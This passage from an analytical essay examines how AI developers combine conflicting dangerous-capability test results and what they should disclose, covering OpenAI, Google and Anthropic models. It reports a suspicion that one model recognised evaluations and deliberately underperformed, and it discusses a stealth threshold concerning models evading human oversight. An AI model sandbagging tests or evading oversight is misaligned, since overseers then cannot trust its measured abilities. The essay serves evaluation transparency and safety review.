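Thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which makes the suspicion worth investigating. But Astra improved greatly on Sequitur's simulation, which was also a test, so it would have to have underperformed only on some tests. Chance or a change in refusals could also explain a slight fall in scores. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both models after finding that they resisted misuse less well, and the two versions of the GPT-6 Astra weights show how much refusals can change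 a raw score.

The conflict didn't affect the High verdict, because nobody suggested that the model had fallen below High. It does matter for the Critical verdict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports doubt that the model is Critical but does not confidently rule it out. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical biological threshold and is developing four scenarios for a more detailed analysis.

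Outside testers also reported different results on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Both findings can be true, since a model can be among the best without being better than its predecessor. They had little bearing on the verdict, because GPT-6 Astra was already at Critical, OpenAI's highest level, and a lack of improvement would not put the new model below it.

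OpenAI used five tests for AI self-improvement. The two initial tests were debugging failed research and writing fast code for OpenAI's chips. In the three secondary tests, the model trains or improves other models. Astra and Sol received different verdicts despite scoring almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index couldn't have decided the verdicts. Thezvi considers the tests good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the models. Part of the verdict therefore again depends on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

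### Several thresholds that Google couldn't rule out

Google's 217-page safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon describes "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models, and Google introduced new safeguards in response. Google couldn't rule out that, without these safeguards, the model was approaching thresholds for help with cyberattacks, help with biological information, and stealth and situational awareness.

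Google's statement that Argon was "approaching" the thresholds is weaker than Anthropic's about Opus 4, because Google didn't say it couldn't rule out that Argon had reached them. To compare the two verdicts, a reader would need to know how close to a threshold counts as "approaching" it, and which results put Argon in that range. Google bases its conclusion on the general rise rather than on any single result.

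The stealth finding also affects how much weight the other results deserve, because a positive result in one area can weaken negative results in others. The stealth threshold concerns a model's potential to undermine or evade human oversight. If Argon might be able to do this, testers should be less sure that a low score on a biology or cyber task reflects its full ability. Google found that Argon recognised evaluations much more often than earlier models did, but the evidence was mixed on whether this changed its behaviour.

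Comparisons with older models would help a reader judge how much Argon improved, but Google compares it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others. Without one reference model across the whole suite, an outsider can't tell whether a model that improved on one test also improved on the others, which is the first thing to know when looking for shared causes.

### What the companies say about weighing results

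For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report, a separate internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Internal critics can catch a shared assumption that the testers missed. But both teams work for Anthropic, and readers of the system card see only the outcome of their exchange.

According to OpenAI's announcement of its 2025 framework, a system rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The announcement does not settle how to reach these verdicts when tests conflict. The groups of tests in the GPT-6.2 card and the count of three in four for GPT-Rosalind-6 come closer to a rule for doing so.

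Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" in which it identifies risks systematically, analyses the model's capabilities and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. The *Frontier Safety Framework* places the level for stealth and situational awareness in its section on machine-learning research and misalignment. Like OpenAI's levels, these describe what the company is looking for, but weighing the evidence remains a matter of judgement.

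A careful reviewer can notice things that a fixed count would miss, such as that four tests share a grader or that one result is probably a refusal. But relying on judgement also lets a developer choose its reasons after seeing the scores. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this happened unless the developer says beforehand which results would change its mind.

More broadly, AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Anthropic partly answers this in its account of Opus 4.5 by giving a reason for discounting the benchmarks and acknowledging how uncertain the biology verdict is. But it doesn't explain how it got from those considerations to a degree of confidence. Developers have little guidance on this, since how to integrate capability results into wider risk models is still an open problem in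 the field.

### What an outsider would need

STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers much of what is missing. Under it, developers would report how each test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human comparison groups performed, and how they interpreted the results. But a developer could report all of this for each test and still leave readers unable to combine the results, because readers also need to know what the tests have in common.

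| What to disclose | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, tools, budget and grader for every test | Group the tests that one fault could spoil |
| All results, including repeated runs and tests later dropped | Check whether the developer selected favourable ones |
| Number of attempts and the rule for counting success | Separate a rise in ability from a change in scoring |
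| Refusals, separately from wrong answers | Put limits on the score without refusals |
| Sources of the questions and results by source | Correct the margin of error for related questions |
| Results for reference models known to have or lack the ability | Estimate likelihood ratios and check the set-up |
| The part of the threshold that each test concerns | Decide whether one result could settle the matter |
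| Exact survey questions, individual answers and length of access | Judge how much a staff consensus adds |
| Disagreements, and results that would have changed the verdict | See which evidence the verdict depends on |

The developer can publish most of this easily because it already has it. The refusal rates for GPT-Rosalind-6 took one line, and they are enough to show that its apparent gain in knowledge over Astra was mostly a change in willingness to answer. Reference models are harder to provide, because for many dangerous capabilities there may be no model that everyone agrees has the ability, and a model with a planted capability is only a partial substitute.

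Some evidence has to stay private. OpenAI withheld the specific findings of its two pandemic experts because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. It could still publish how long the experts worked, how many approaches they tried and how they decided what counted as novel. An independent reviewer with access to the full record would have to check the findings themselves.
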